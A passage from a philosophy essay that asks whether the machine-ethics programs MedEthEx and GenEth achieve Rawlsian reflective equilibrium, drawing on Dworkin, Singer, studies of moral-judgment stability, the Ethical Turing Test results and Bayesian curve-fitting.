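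Rawls went further in the first edition, in a passage quoted in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course. He called moral philosophy "Socratic" and said that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them, even if the principles are "a perfect fit". He left this remark out of the corresponding section of the revised edition. MedEthEx and GenEth, by contrast, stop learning once their principles fit perfectly, until someone adds another case.

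*The Independence of Moral Theory* (Rawls, 1975), which Rawls gave as a lecture in 1974, leaves the least room for fixed verdicts. It holds that no judgments "on any level of generality" are in principle immune to revision, whether they are judgments about particular cases or general convictions. Rawls also required people to make their revised judgments with conviction and confidence, so a principle cannot simply overrule the hospital's ethicist, who has to come to see the case differently herself.

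One reading of Rawls might still accommodate the programs. The procedure for narrow reflective equilibrium in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* requires a person to revise one side of each conflict but leaves open how to choose, so someone who always revised the principle would still be following it.

Someone who has only ever revised her principles may well be following the method, if she considered each conflict and found the principle less plausible every time. Reflective equilibrium doesn't require anyone to have actually given up a judgment. But a policy of always changing the principle, adopted before any conflict has arisen, rules out comparing the plausibility of the principle with that of the judgment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that the method is incompatible with singling out any class of judgments or principles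 in advance as justified on some other basis. The objection to such a policy relies only on Rawls's claim, made in all three texts, that a principle could be a reason to give up a judgment.

### Whether the programs ever count a principle against a verdict

The claim about the programs is harder to defend in its original form, because GenEth asks the user to resolve contradictions between cases, and the user can do so by changing a verdict.

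This was an addition to the Andersons' earlier plans. In 2009, they described a future learner that would find two dilemmas with the same profile but different recommended actions. They said there must then be an unrevealed relevant feature or a need for a wider range of values. They did not mention that one of the recommendations might be wrong.

When GenEth does offer that possibility, it relies on the general commitment that cases alike in every relevant respect deserve the same verdict. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* gives a closely related example of a very general moral judgment, that two actions with all the same non-moral properties must also have the same moral properties. GenEth's check for implausible verdicts also relies on general commitments, because it uses the duties the user has confirmed.

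In both checks, then, something more general than a verdict gives a reason to reconsider the verdict. The objection therefore has to be narrower: the principle that GenEth learns never gives such a reason, however well it fits the other cases. That still matters, because the Andersons call the learned principle the result of reflective equilibrium, while the general commitments used in the checks are ones that the program or the user had before learning began.

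Another reply is that the ethicists did their reflecting earlier. By the time someone enters a verdict, it may already result from years of comparing cases and principles, and need no correction. Anderson and Anderson give some support for this when they say that biomedical ethics grew out of problems facing doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards, and that long discussion of specific cases has led to a consensus on them.

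But they also believe that MedEthEx's principle was implicit in that consensus and that nobody had ever stated it. If so, no ethicist had compared her verdicts with it. Reflective equilibrium requires people to know the principles behind their judgments, so the ethicists cannot have been in reflective equilibrium with this one. They might have been in equilibrium with more general principles, such as respect for autonomy. That would make their verdicts more trustworthy, but it would not show how they would react to the new principle.

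*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* raises a further problem for the reply. In it, Rawls excludes judgments that people reach by consciously and systematically applying principles, because nobody can honestly test a principle with judgments it produced. Suppose the hospital's ethicists had brought all their verdicts into line with an explicit rule about refusals. The program could recover that rule from their verdicts, but the perfect fit would be no evidence that the rule was right.

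Past reflection also cannot settle a conflict that arises later, and the disputed verdict is usually the newest one. When the ethicist in the first example considered the woman with the bacterial infection, any earlier agreement between her rule and her decisions no longer held.

The most promising defence is to assess the ethicist and the program together. The program finds a principle, the ethicist looks at it, and she can then edit any case she has come to doubt, so the pair can revise in both directions.

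Wide reflective equilibrium requires, among other things, comparing a new principle with an independent theory. Anderson and colleagues did this when they noted that the learned principle supported Ross's view of harm and benefit. The comparison happened to confirm the principle, and they do not report reconsidering any verdict because of it.

The partnership in MedEthEx was incomplete because some of the verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock's published work. Using their printed conclusions as examples gave them no chance to see the learned principle and respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar difficulty for philosophers who build theories on the public's verdicts, because the people who make the judgments are not the ones who adjust the principles. Such a philosopher can still reject some of the public's judgments, and the Andersons' own ethicist could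 have rejected one of Buchanan and Brock's verdicts. But the judgments would then belong to different people, whereas the recipe for narrow equilibrium describes one person bringing her own views into line.

The principle is also meant to influence the doctors who use it. A doctor who consults MedEthEx may change her mind about a patient's refusal of treatment because the principle conflicts with her judgment. Anderson and colleagues wanted this kind of correction because they thought that Ross, by leaving conflicts of duty to intuition, allowed people to rationalise whatever they felt like doing. Experts' verdicts shape the principle during training, and the principle then shapes doctors' judgments, but Rawls's method needs both influences on the same person's views. The principle can correct the doctor's judgments but not the experts', although experts can presumably rationalise too.

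If the ethicist and the program are assessed as a unit, the objection no longer shows that reflective equilibrium is absent, only that the ethicist alone can revise verdicts that conflict with the learned principle. The ethicist would have to notice the problem and decide to act on it without any prompt.

### Narrow equilibrium or explication

Narrow reflective equilibrium looks like a better description than wide, since it needs only minor corrections to judgments and no study of rival theories.

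The programs certainly don't carry out the wide version. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also cover all the positive cases, but MedEthEx's learner returns only one set, partly because it favors clauses that restrict few duties. A person seeking wide equilibrium would want to see the alternatives and the arguments for each. She might have moral reasons to prefer a clause that restricts more duties, such as one that never lets a doctor accept a misinformed refusal when severe harm would follow.

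GenEth fits the narrow description fairly well when its user corrects an odd verdict, whether prompted or not. MedEthEx fits it less well. Rawls says that narrow equilibrium describes a person's sense of justice more or less as it is, but allows for "the smoothing out of certain irregularities". MedEthEx cannot treat any verdict as irregular, so it does less than this, unless making no corrections also counts as smoothing.

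Rawls's 1951 term "explication" describes what MedEthEx does more exactly than "reflective equilibrium" does. Explication is the search for principles that reproduce a given set of judgments, and it leaves open whether those judgments should be kept. The Andersons could reasonably recognise their method in the paper they cite, since much of that paper is about explication.

### Process, end state and assistance

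*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* distinguishes a state that someone's beliefs might be in, a method that a person might use, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. The claim that a program follows reflective equilibrium can mean at least three things: that it carries out the method, that it reaches the state, or that it helps a person do either.

As a model of the process of reflective equilibrium, MedEthEx leaves out the choice Rawls described between revising a principle and revising a judgment that conflicts with it. GenEth includes a version of this choice when two cases contradict each other, but not when a case conflicts with the learned principle.

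Both programs produce a principle that agrees with every stored verdict when learning succeeds, but this agreement is not enough for the *end state* of reflective equilibrium. Suppose a hospital trained MedEthEx on the verdicts of a doctor who accepts every refusal to save time on second conversations. The program would learn a single clause that favours whatever the patient has said, and it would match his verdicts perfectly. This would not be reflective equilibrium. The doctor stands to gain from his verdicts, so they aren't considered judgments, and he has not asked himself whether he can accept the rule they imply.

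A better-trained program would have better verdicts, but its principle would match them no more closely. Whether an agreement is reflective depends on what the person did to reach it, and the stored cases do not record this. An ethicist who had tested her views against every serious rival and one who had copied her answers from a textbook could produce files with identical profiles and verdicts.

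Anderson and Anderson claim to have given credence to Rawls's method, but their result supports at most part of it. They report that the principle learned from four cases gives the correct answer for the other 14. If so, this is some evidence that a few clear verdicts can yield a principle that extends to further cases, which Rawls's method also assumes. But no verdict was revised to fit a principle, so the result provides no evidence about whether revising judgments in the light of principles improves them.

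The claim to *assist* a person is the easiest to defend. Rawls thought that people might change their judgments once they saw the principles behind them, and both programs can make such a principle explicit. MedEthEx's clauses may have been the first explicit statement of a rule that bioethicists were already following. GenEth also finds inconsistencies that its user may have overlooked. Anderson and Anderson also hoped that spelling out the features of a dilemma and their intensities would resolve some disputes between ethicists, or at least show exactly where they disagree.

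How much two-way revision takes place depends on the person using GenEth. One ethicist may read the learned clauses, find one she cannot accept, and reconsider the verdict that produced it. Another may enter her cases, see that the program reports no contradiction, and accept the principle. GenEth would treat both ethicists the same way.

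## Whether expert verdicts should be treated as data

When a reliable instrument's reading contradicts a scientist's theory, she should normally revise the theory rather than the reading. If expert verdicts were evidence about right and wrong in the same way, that would be a good reason for MedEthEx and GenEth never to revise them. The Andersons' case for relying on ethicists comes close to treating verdicts this way, a view that goes back to Ross.

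### Convictions, expertise and agreement

Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", in a passage that Hooker and Kim quote in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. He compared them to sense perceptions, the data of a natural science. On this view, a moral theory that contradicts these convictions has the same problem as a physical theory that contradicts what people see.

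Ross thought that moral data could be corrected. He wrote that some perceptions are illusions, and that people likewise have to reject some moral convictions when these conflict with others that stand up better to reflection. On his view, then, only another conviction can give us reason to reject one. A clause that a program has generated is not yet anybody's conviction, so it has no force against the hospital ethicist's verdict until someone considers the clause and comes to believe it.

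The Andersons also address whose convictions count. They say in a 2011 text, which Hooker and Kim also quote, that thinking long and deeply about ethical matters produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas.

Expertise is a reason to prefer an ethicist's verdict to a passer-by's, but a weaker reason to treat it as final. Radiologists read X-rays better than most people, yet hospitals still sometimes ask for a second reading. Radiologists can also learn from biopsies and later scans which of their readings were wrong. An ethicist who advised staff to accept a patient's refusal of treatment never gets a comparable result, so practice doesn't correct her mistakes in the same way.

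*The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments* (Cloos 2009) discusses the "input objection" to reflective equilibrium, which holds that the method cannot justify principles if the judgments it starts from have no credibility. Richard Brandt pressed this objection against Rawls. Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, conceded that it would be good to have satisfactory credentials for considered judgments. Cloos proposes to filter out bad judgments and give the remaining ones weight as evidence, while still treating them as fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise notes that the method leaves judgments open to revision even when people view them as empirical data. Treating expert verdicts as data is therefore not enough to justify holding them fixed.

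The Andersons' other safeguard is to rely on agreement among ethicists. They hold that ethicists agree about the right action in many particular cases, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect consensus to be easier to reach on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other.

Agreement among experts protects against independent errors better than shared ones. Suppose five ethicists each get a certain kind of yes-or-no case wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together about once in 100,000 cases. If their mistakes all come from a textbook they studied as students, they could all be wrong one time in ten.

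The rule is also easier to apply to learning than to acting. A system that reminds a patient to take medicine must either notify the overseer of a refusal or not, so staying out of a disputed case is in effect a decision not to notify. Hooker and Kim likewise say that not making a choice is itself a choice.

Anderson and Anderson mention, as a possible extension, a way to treat verdicts more like ordinary evidence. A clause could carry a probability that reflects how large a majority of ethicists supported the verdicts behind it, so a clause learned from a unanimous verdict would be more certain than one learned from a narrow majority. This would change only the certainty of a clause, and every verdict would still be accepted.

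### Dworkin's two models

In his 1973 essay "The Original Position", later included in his book *Taking Rights Seriously*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what would justify Rawls's practice of adjusting both principles and judgments. He distinguished two ways of understanding the relation between moral intuitions and moral theory.

On the *natural model*, moral principles exist independently of us and intuitions are observations of them. The theorist is like a natural historian who reconstructs an animal from its bone fragments. On the *constructive model*, the theorist is like a sculptor who carves the animal that best fits a pile of bones, without supposing that such an animal ever lived. This model requires people who act on their judgments, especially officials with power over others, to fit those judgments into a coherent programme, but it does not deny that moral truths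 exist.

The models differ on how to treat an intuition that persists despite conflicting with a principle. Dworkin imagined an official who thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as successful murder, but also thinks that guilt depends only on a person's intent. The official can't find a principle that reconciles the two beliefs.

Under the natural model, an official who can't reconcile two of his moral intuitions should keep both. An astronomer doesn't discard clear observations because nobody can yet explain them together, and the official can likewise trust that a reconciling principle exists even if nobody ever finds it. Under the constructive model, he has to give one up now, even if he hopes a better theory will later let him restore it. Dworkin's reason for this requirement is fairness. When officials act only on a public theory, other people can test, debate and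 predict their decisions, and an official can't pass off prejudice or self-interest as a special intuition about one case.

Treating verdicts as fixed fits the natural model. When GenEth reports a contradiction between two cases, Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that nobody has entered yet. An astronomer is similarly confident that conflicting observations have an explanation. The learner treats every new verdict the same way, since it always responds to a conflict with the principle by looking for other clauses.

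The Andersons' reasons for wanting a principle, however, belong to the constructive model. They want a machine's rules to be explicit so that people can trace its choice of action to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. They also describe principles as a way to control unanticipated behaviour. These are reasons to care whether the rule as a whole is defensible. In the earlier winter vaccine example, the expert's verdict produced a rule under which severe harm alone no longer justifies a second conversation with a misinformed patient. On the constructive model, the expert should ask whether the hospital could defend that rule in public. If it could not, she would have a reason to give up her verdict, even if she still felt convinced of it.

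The rule about agreement is also easier to justify on the constructive model. Dworkin observed that a community can build a theory from only those convictions that all its members hold. On the natural model, he said, each member would object that the group was discarding accurate observations. An ethicist who feels sure of her verdict might object in the same way when the Andersons leave it out because her colleagues disagree. The Andersons could answer that the disagreement is evidence that she is mistaken. Dworkin accepted that disagreement may be a reason to reexamine an intuition, but he denied that it is a reason to abandon one that still seems right afterward.

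### When scientists reject an observation

Rawls compared his method to the way scientists sometimes set observations aside. Dworkin thought the comparison misleading. He wrote that, on the natural model, dropping an intuition to fit a theory would be "cooking the evidence", as if a naturalist rubbed out the footprints that didn't match his description of the animal.

Dworkin gave the example of a mirage. A traveller who sees water in the desert and finds only sand concludes that there was never any water. But physicists still have to explain why people see mirages, so they supplement their other laws with laws of optics. In reflective equilibrium, Dworkin argued, a person may set a conviction aside without any such explanation, even when the conviction remains as strong as ever.

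The last part of this is open to dispute. Rawls required people to hold their revised judgments with conviction, so a person who still feels the old conviction just as strongly hasn't finished revising. But Dworkin was right that Rawls did not require people to explain why a judgment went wrong, though Rawls thought it desirable.

Suppose the hospital ethicist remembers that the woman with the infection resembled her sister, who died after refusing treatment. The resemblance would explain her verdict but have no bearing on what staff should do, so even the natural model would allow her to withdraw it. If she finds no such explanation, the natural model favours keeping the verdict, while the constructive model may still favour giving it up. MedEthEx is stricter than either model because it cannot take explanations of error into account, so a verdict that an ethicist could easily discredit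 would constrain the clauses as firmly as any other.

Rawls separated ethics from physics on this point. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he compared an account of a person's sense of justice with a linguist's account of native speakers' sense of which sentences are grammatical. Speakers who learn an attractive theory of their grammar might change their sense of what is correct, though Rawls didn't expect a large change. A more attractive theory of the planets cannot change how they move. Moral judgments can change when people see the principles behind them, and Rawls thought they sometimes should.

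MedEthEx's learner uses expert verdicts much as a linguist uses the judgments of native speakers. If speakers consistently reject a sentence that the linguist's rules allow, the linguist has to amend the rules, because the speakers are the authority on their own language. Ethicists are an authority on what ethicists think, but it takes a further argument to show that they have the same authority over whether staff should accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

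### Singer's objection

Peter Singer thinks that even reflective equilibrium gives judgments about cases too much authority. In 1974 he asked why anyone should test a moral theory against such judgments. He suggested assuming instead that they probably derive from "discarded religious systems", from warped views of sex, or from customs that once helped a group to survive (quoted in Weissbord, *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*).

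Singer contrasted Rawls with the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. As Schmidt explains in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, Singer read Sidgwick as reasoning from self-evident general axioms to particular cases. On that reading, agreement with everyday moral judgments may persuade people to accept a theory but does nothing to justify it.

Singer returned to the subject in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), using two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and condemn pushing the stranger.

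Many philosophers accepted both verdicts and looked for a principle that would justify the difference. One proposal was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means to save the others. But in a variant, the diverted trolley loops back towards the five and stops only because it hits a large man on the loop. He too is a means of saving them, yet most people think diverting the trolley is right. Singer notes that other plausible principles have also run into counterexamples.

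Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, tried instead to explain why people have the two reactions. He scanned people's brains while they judged such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the case involved harming someone in a close and personal way. Singer argued that evolution could account for this, because for most of human history people could do violence to one another only at close range, so we react more strongly to pushing a man to his death than to throwing a switch. He concluded that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the cases. He called Greene's results preliminary and accepted that such data cannot prove a moral conclusion without further argument.

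A GenEth user could easily reproduce the pattern Singer criticises. If she rated both trolley cases only for the number of lives lost and saved, the cases would have the same profile but opposite verdicts, and GenEth would report a contradiction. She could remove it by adding a feature for physical contact. The resulting principle would fit her verdicts, but on Singer's account the new feature would record the cause of her reaction rather than a reason for it.

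Singer suggests that people's views on suicide and voluntary euthanasia may come from Christianity's dominance of their society for nearly 2,000 years, and that these intuitions can outlast the religious belief. Refusing life-saving treatment raises closely related questions. An ethicist who wants staff to press a dying patient again to accept treatment may be responding to the patient's interests or to a teaching about suicide that the ethicist no longer accepts, but the program would receive the same verdict in either case.

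One reply is that Singer depends on intuitions too. He claims that it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed by a method that was available a million years ago. Most readers will agree, but this is a moral judgment that he doesn't derive from Greene's data. His argument therefore uses some intuitions as reasons to distrust others, which wide reflective equilibrium allows. A person following that method can treat the evolutionary explanation as a background theory that counts against her verdict on the footbridge case.

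Singer partly accepts this. He says he has no objection to wide reflective equilibrium if it is wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. But he thinks it then stops being a distinctive method, because it can include even the attempt to build ethics from self-evident axioms. Schmidt answers that the method still excludes beliefs that are immune to scrutiny. If a belief were totally fixed, everything that follows deductively from it would be fixed too, leaving nothing to weigh when conflicts arose.

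MedEthEx treats its training verdicts as data. Once the verdict on the misinformed cancer patient is fixed, it also determines the answer for any patient whose refusal of treatment is just as misinformed and who has more to lose. Singer and Schmidt would both object to this, although they disagree about reflective equilibrium.

### How stable moral judgments are

Moral judgments would be poor data if they depended on what a person had considered just before. Psychologists and philosophers have tested for this effect, including in professional philosophers.

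In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical cases to more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and non-academics. They varied the order of the cases, some of which resembled the trolley pair. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect.

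Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), also tested framing, which is describing the same outcomes in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were again as susceptible as other academics. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait and were encouraged to think about other ways of describing the case, or among people who reported expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

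These results weaken the expertise defence, but they come from hypothetical cases that are hard to judge consistently. They don't show that ethicists waver over whether to rescue a drowning child. The Andersons can reply that they chose cases on which ethicists agree. But in a GenEth session, as in the experiments, the ethicist judges similar cases one after another. The program also prompts her for cases that contradict earlier ones. If she would have judged a case differently at another point in the series, the principle will depend on the order of the cases.

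In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They did so more often when they took longer to answer or found the decision harder.

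The participants were not ethicists, and some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, MedEthEx and GenEth store only one verdict per case, so their data don't distinguish an answer that an ethicist would give every time from one that she would reverse next week. Asking her about the case again would show whether her answer is stable, and an unstable answer could serve as a warning sign.

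People also revise general beliefs in response to cases. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015), participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then considered a single dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people reject the action that would do the most good. Afterward they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change was still present several hours later.

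MedEthEx and GenEth also revise principles to fit verdicts on cases, so the programs resemble something that people really do. The experiment doesn't show that the participants were right to revise their principles, and a utilitarian would say that they should have revised their verdict on the dilemma instead. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are another reason for caution, because the philosophers' principles in their experiment shifted with an irrelevant factor, the order of the cases.

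### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson offer a comparison with ethicists' answers as evidence for GenEth's principles. They call it an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. A machine passes if a significant number of its answers match those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas, but Anderson and Anderson do not say how many that is.

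Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas in which GenEth had produced a principle: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases used to train GenEth, and the rest were new. The driving questions, for example, covered the six training cases and two new ones, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and one about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay.

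| Ethicists | Answers that matched GenEth's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two ethicists | 25 of 28 each | 89% |
| One ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| One ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |

All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. Anderson and Anderson take this as evidence of a consensus.

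That consensus looks stronger than it is because one of the five ethicists was the project's own, and she agreed with GenEth every time. Without her, the rate of agreement falls only from 88 to about 85 per cent, but the majorities are more fragile. The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 dilemmas, with no more than two in any one, so six dilemmas had two dissenters and five had one. On the six with two dissenters, the other four ethicists split evenly.

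Another difficulty is that about 60 per cent of the test questions came from GenEth's training cases, whose verdicts its principle matches by construction. These questions measured whether other ethicists shared the verdicts that had gone into the program, and the ethicists' agreement suggests that those verdicts were not eccentric. Only the remaining questions tested whether the principle gives acceptable answers to new cases, and the figure of 88 per cent combines both kinds.

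The most contested area was treatment refusal, where MedEthEx had relied on consensus. Anderson and Anderson respond that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. They also think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the relevant features more obvious. This might remove some misunderstandings, but it might also lead ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses and hide disagreement about whether those are the right ones.

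Anderson and Anderson say that the test "verified" their principles, but it measured agreement with ethicists. How far that agreement supports correctness depends on the issues that divide Ross, Dworkin and Singer. If ethicists are independent and fairly reliable observers of moral facts, their agreement is some evidence that a principle is correct. If they share a mistaken assumption, a principle that reproduces the mistake will pass the test, and a better principle may fail it. R. M. Hare, whom Weissbord quotes, made a similar objection to Rawls. He argued that people's actual moral judgments can be used to check only anthropological theories, which are about what people think they ought to do.

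The test also used the dissenting answers only to calculate a score. Anderson and Anderson do not report showing the ethicists the principle behind GenEth's answers, or asking whether they wanted to reconsider. The ethicist who disagreed seven times might have changed some of her answers after seeing the principle, or she might have found a case that counted against it.

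## What could entitle a principle to overrule a verdict

If the Andersons had shown the dissenting ethicist the principle behind GenEth's answers, she could have asked why it should count against her judgment. The program built the principle from other verdicts, so the principle seems to have only their authority. When a new verdict contradicts it, the obvious conclusion is that the program generalised too far.

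In the hospital's file, the old rule fits the ethicist's first twelve verdicts but not her thirteenth, on the woman who refused antibiotics. The amended rule, which adds a clause about fatal refusals and near-certain cures, fits all thirteen. Since both rules fit the first twelve verdicts, those verdicts give no reason to prefer the old one. The old rule can count against the thirteenth verdict only if something other than its fit with the earlier ones supports it.

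The thirteenth verdict doesn't settle the matter either. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2015) argues that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false. The assumption is that intuitive judgments about cases are a good way to find the truth.

### Many verdicts against one

Scientists sometimes disregard a measurement because it lies far from the trend in all the others. *Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson, 2002) similarly describes reflective equilibrium as fitting a curve to data. The data are people's intuitions about the right action in particular cases, and the curves are sets of moral principles. A curve that bends enough can pass through every point, but it will follow the errors as well as the real pattern. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and it makes the curve worse at predicting new points.

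Hanson uses a Bayesian method, which scores each candidate curve by multiplying its *prior* by its *likelihood*. The prior is how plausible the curve was before anyone saw the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the curve were true, given how often the measurements go wrong.

Suppose the hospital ethicist is equally likely to err in every case and her errors are independent. Suppose also that, before seeing any verdicts, someone thought the old rule ten times as plausible as the amended one because it is simpler. The ethicist made one error in thirteen verdicts if the old rule is right, and none if the amended rule is right. If her error rate is e, her verdicts are (1 − e)/e times as likely under the amended rule as under the old one.

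| Error rate | Likelihood of the amended rule relative to the old one | Rule with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as high | Amended, by about 10 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 times as high | Old, by 10 to 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 times as high | Old, by about 4 to 1 |

The more error one expects in verdicts, the more one should trust a simple rule over any one of them. Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* sums up this reasoning as "more noise means simpler curves" and applies it to theories of knowledge.

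If the error rate were zero, the old rule could not be true, however plausible it had seemed beforehand. MedEthEx and GenEth behave as if the rate were zero. In *Minimal Morality*, a blog post, Hanson considers the opposite extreme, where errors are so large that people should trust only the simplest pattern in their intuitions. He thinks this pattern is that it is usually good for people to get what they want. A hospital that followed that principle would probably accept nearly every informed refusal.

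Both rules imply all twelve earlier verdicts, so the number of verdicts makes no difference to the table. Earlier verdicts matter when they make the rule harder to amend. Suppose three of the twelve patients had also refused a near-certain cure for a fatal illness, and the ethicist had accepted their refusals. An exception for the woman would then need a further condition to separate her from them, and each extra condition makes the amended rule less plausible in advance. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, a paper on theories of knowledge, Weatherson (2003) uses a similar test for faulty intuitions, in which respecting them would mean giving up a simple and largely successful theory for a complicated, disjunctive one.

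By this standard, MedEthEx's principle gives little reason to overrule a new verdict. It is a disjunction of four clauses, each covering exactly one of the four training verdicts, so those verdicts show hardly any trend that a fifth could depart from. The Andersons' report that the principle gives the correct answer in the other 14 cases is better evidence for it. If ethicists judged those cases without consulting the principle, it predicted verdicts that the program had not used to construct it.

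Even a long run of agreeing verdicts can mislead. Beckstead (2013), in a philosophy dissertation that develops Hanson's comparison, imagines two faulty compasses. The first wobbles at random around north, so someone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. The second wobbles around a single earlier reading, so further readings only repeat the original mistake. If the hospital ethicist learned from one persuasive teacher to defer to patients, her twelve verdicts could resemble readings of the second compass.

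The table also depends on the disputed assumption that simpler moral rules are more likely to be true. Ross thought that no rule, simple or complex, settles conflicts between duties. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, thinks that ethicists should worry about fitting theories too closely to cases, but accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker, since a more complex theory may explain more. Powers also points out that forecasters can test a weather model by looking at the sky, whereas ethicists have no comparable test.

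Finally, verdicts can have an error rate only if there is something for them to be wrong about. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that there can be no real error without an objectively right answer. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for revising intuitions to make a theory simpler or more consistent assumes that there are moral facts. Dworkin's constructive model justifies revision differently, on the ground that officials owe the public a coherent policy whether or not moral facts exist. But that would be a reason of fairness to set the verdict aside, and would not show that the verdict was probably mistaken.

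### Formal requirements

Some requirements apply to verdicts on any subject, so they do not get their authority from the verdicts. Consistency is the least controversial of these requirements, but it does not determine which of two contradictory commitments an ethicist should give up.

*Dominance* is more demanding. It requires that a right action stay right if its profile improves, an inference built into the lower bounds of MedEthEx's clauses. The verdict that staff should accept a misinformed refusal of a life-saving antibiotic violates dominance when combined with either of two older verdicts, one on the cancer patient and the other on the patient with the facial growth.

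The number of verdicts on each side therefore matters. If errors are independent and each verdict has a one in ten chance of being wrong, it is nine times as likely that only the new verdict is wrong as that only the two older ones are. This calculation also assumes that the list of duties is complete. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* makes a similar point about judgments in general, that the sheer number on one side could outweigh a commitment that seems solid.

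Hooker and Kim want formal requirements to replace experts' intuitions. They say that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant details can influence it. They also doubt that professionals' intuitions are much better than anyone else's, although they admit in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs. Engineers develop self-driving cars partly because human error causes accidents, so Hooker and Kim think it makes little sense to base a machine's ethics on fallible human intuition. A system trained on consensus also cannot help with the dilemmas that divide ethicists, where the Andersons hoped machines would make breakthroughs.

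One of their objections is less convincing, because MedEthEx does not add up scores. They imagine a company that has a manager falsely convicted of fraud to raise its share price, which benefits 10,000 people. They say the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but only at −2 if only one person benefited. But MedEthEx's full autonomy clause sets no bound on the other duties, so no amount of benefit can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal.

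Hooker and Kim's own theory starts from the idea that people act for reasons. An action therefore has a conditional form, which they call an *action plan*: if certain conditions hold, do this. If the conditions justify the action for one person, they justify it for everyone who meets them. The agent must therefore be able to believe, without irrationality, that the plan could still work if everyone who met its conditions carried it out. Hooker and Kim call this the generalisation principle. For an agent *a* with conditions *C* and action *A*, the plan passes only if:

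◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means that the agent can rationally believe what follows. The part beginning with ∀ means that everyone who meets the conditions acts on them.

Their first example is a shopper who sees an unguarded display of watches. He plans to steal a watch if he would like a new one and can get away with it. Many other customers also want a watch and could get away with stealing one. If they all stole one, the shop would lock up the watches and hire guards, and he could no longer get away with it. The plan fails because he cannot rationally believe that his reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted on them.

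In the second example, an ambulance driver with no emergency is late for an appointment with his boss. He plans to use the siren whenever he is late to meet his boss, traffic will make him miss the appointment, and he can get away with it. This plan passes the test. Ambulance drivers are rarely late to meet their bosses in heavy traffic, so the city would not notice even if they all used their sirens when it happened.

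Hooker and Kim reply that the plan misdescribes his reasons. He would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children from day care because his engine wouldn't start, so the boss and the traffic aren't essential. His real plan is to use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time, he would otherwise be late, and he can get away with it. If every driver did that, the city would start monitoring ambulances, so the plan fails. They therefore require an action plan to be *maximal*, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly.

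GenEth has no such requirement, and its users can rescue a verdict much as the driver rescues his plan. Suppose the hospital ethicist says the woman's case is special because her illness is an infection. Someone could ask whether the ethicist would want staff to try again if the woman had refused equally effective treatment for a heart condition. If so, the infection is not the ethicist's reason, and a clause that mentions it would protect her verdict without explaining it.

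Hooker and Kim also use their theory against one of the Andersons' verdicts. In the medication example, the Andersons hold that the system should not notify the overseer when a patient refuses medicine that would only make them a little more comfortable, because notifying would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with what someone plans to do, and that the patient may prefer that the overseer not know without having a plan that notifying would interfere with. Their theory also requires agents to do the most good they can without violating its other principles. Since they assume that notifying would do more good, the theory implies that the system should notify.

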